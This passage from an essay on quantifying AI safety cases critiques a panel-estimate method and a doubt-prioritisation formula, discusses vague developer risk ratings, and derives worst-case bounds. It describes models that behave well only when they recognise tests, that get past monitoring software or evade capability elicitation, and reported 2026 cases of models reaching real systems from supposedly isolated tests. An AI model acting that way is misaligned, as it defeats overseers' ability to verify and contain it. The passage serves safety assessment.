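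The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight doubts about the cyber safety case was justified. It gave 71% to cyber risks developing faster than monitoring can follow, 69% to serious attacks staying undisclosed, and 67% to developers having reasons not to shut a model down. Seven of the eight estimates were between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the possibility that a model schemes to evade the fine-tuning that testers use to bring out its abilities.

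Over ten repeated runs, the answers typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because it lets other people reproduce the figures. But 50 instances of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different experience. The narrow range of the seven answers may also reflect the model's habits more than the doubts themselves. Forecasting questions with known answers can't settle this, because few of them resemble a question about whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

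Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the calculated confidence is more useful for comparing arguments than as an absolute figure, and they expect human experts to stay involved for now. Their main practical recommendation is to bring in outside reviewers to look for flaws in the safety case, because developers who want to release a model are likely to favour evidence that it is safe.

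They also propose a score for deciding which doubts to investigate first. It adds the probability that a doubt is justified to the confidence that the developers would gain by refuting it, and divides the total by the effort required. Their example has two doubts, one about slow detection and the other about pressure to keep the model online:

(0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

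The developers would therefore investigate slow detection first. That order seems reasonable, but the formula can also give a high rank to a doubt that has no effect on confidence. If such a doubt had a probability of 0.9 and took the same effort to investigate as the first doubt, it would score 1.5 and rank above both. Barrett and colleagues let developers change the weights and advise them to test how much the weights matter. Multiplying probability by effect would fix the problem more directly and give the same order in their example.

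A more promising proposal is for developers to put a probability into the claim itself. For example, they could claim at most a given percentage chance that cyber misuse will cause more than a stated amount of damage or number of deaths. That would supply the missing *q* and force them to say what counts as unacceptable.

### The whole system

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start from the whole system, whereas an inability argument focuses on what the model can do. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the approach covers both narrow AI components and systems built on frontier models. Habli and colleagues want AI developers to keep the established norms of safety engineering, such as sensitivity to context, traceability and effort in proportion to the risk.

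Context matters a great deal for a general-purpose model, because the same model may draft emails in one product and control a company's servers in another. A test score is not enough to tell how much damage a mistake would do in each. A whole-system argument would have to cover the model's permissions, the people who check its output and the means of stopping the system. An assessor would need the same facts to justify a low worst value, *w*.

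The approach does not remove the difficulties that Barrett and colleagues met. A larger argument has more claims, so multiplying the confidence in each would give an even lower result. The BIG argument is therefore better suited to helping developers decide what the safety case has to cover, and the calculation to helping them find its weak parts.

### What developers publish

Developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper on safety cases for training. It is harder to make a safety case for training than for release, because the finished model does not exist yet and much of the evidence has to come from earlier models or partly trained versions. The claim that this evidence applies to the new model is therefore one of the most important in the argument.

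Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The second rating is less favourable, but readers cannot tell from the wording by how much, because the ratings include neither a probability of harm nor Anthropic's confidence in them.

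"Low" could mean that harm is unlikely if the supporting argument is right, or that it is unlikely even after allowing for a mistake in the argument. The two probabilities can differ greatly. For example, a developer's argument might imply a one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm in a year, but there might be a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of harm could be as high as one in 100. The overall chance could then be as high as about one in 2,000, or roughly fifty times the figure that the argument supports. One reader might reasonably call both figures "low" and another might not, just as the teams in the ammonia exercise used the word "likely" differently.

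A developer could fix this without inventing a precise probability by attaching a probability range to each rating word and saying whether the rating allows for errors in the developer's own argument. Outsiders could then compare ratings from different companies and check over the years whether the frequency of events fell within the stated ranges.

### What replaces a demand

Engineers can measure failure rates per demand for a reactor protection system and per mile or trip for a car. For an AI model, a query is a poor unit for measuring serious misuse. An attacker may need thousands of queries for one attack, and a billion harmless answers to other people are little evidence of whether that attacker will succeed. Failures also come in clusters, because someone who finds a way round the safeguards can tell others.

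The worst-case formula does not depend on having such a unit. An assessor can apply it to a period, such as the first six months after release, and to harm above a stated size. If the claim is that the chance of such harm is at most one in 10,000, the doubt is 5% and the worst value is one in 100, the bound is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

This is about six times the claimed figure, and the reasoning is the same as for an airliner. Evidence for any of the three inputs is hard to find.

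Accident-free operation is weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than for a self-driving car. Six months without serious harm is only one period, and the developer may replace the model or give it new tools before the next. The record also includes only the failures that operators notice. A car crash leaves visible damage, but attackers try to hide what they have done and may never reveal that a model helped them. Counting near misses, such as attempts that the safeguards stopped, would provide more data, but only about detected attempts.

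Tests also provide weaker evidence of safety if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model is safe, and assigns a 5% chance that it is dangerous in a way tests would reveal and a 5% chance that it is dangerous but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. A long series of successful tests can rule out the first danger but not the second, so the assessor's confidence can rise only to 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%. To raise it further, developers need evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour in recognizable tests, such as unobtrusive monitoring in ordinary use or an examination of the model's internal workings.

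In principle, fallback claims also work for frontier AI models. The inability argument about cyberattacks is that the model would not help attackers much even without safeguards, so the safeguards it actually has can serve as a fallback. If there is a 5% chance that the inability claim is false, and good evidence that the safeguards would then prevent serious harm nine times out of ten, the doubt adds at most 0.5% to the bound instead of 5%. But the evidence has to allow for shared mistakes, because testers who underestimate a model's ability to attack computers may also underestimate its ability to get past the software that monitors it.

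This kind of fallback can fail. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had reached real systems from tests that staff believed were isolated. Isolation normally makes it acceptable to test dangerous abilities, since an attack inside a closed environment should harm nobody. An assessor who had set *w* close to zero for these tests because of the isolation would have been wrong. If a model gets into a real system, that also weakens any claim that it cannot attack one.

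These incidents do not give a failure rate, because they became known through the failures. But developers run many such tests, and could publish how many relied on isolation and in how many of those an audit found a way out, whether or not a model had used it. Assessors could then estimate how often at least one of the assumptions behind these safety cases fails.
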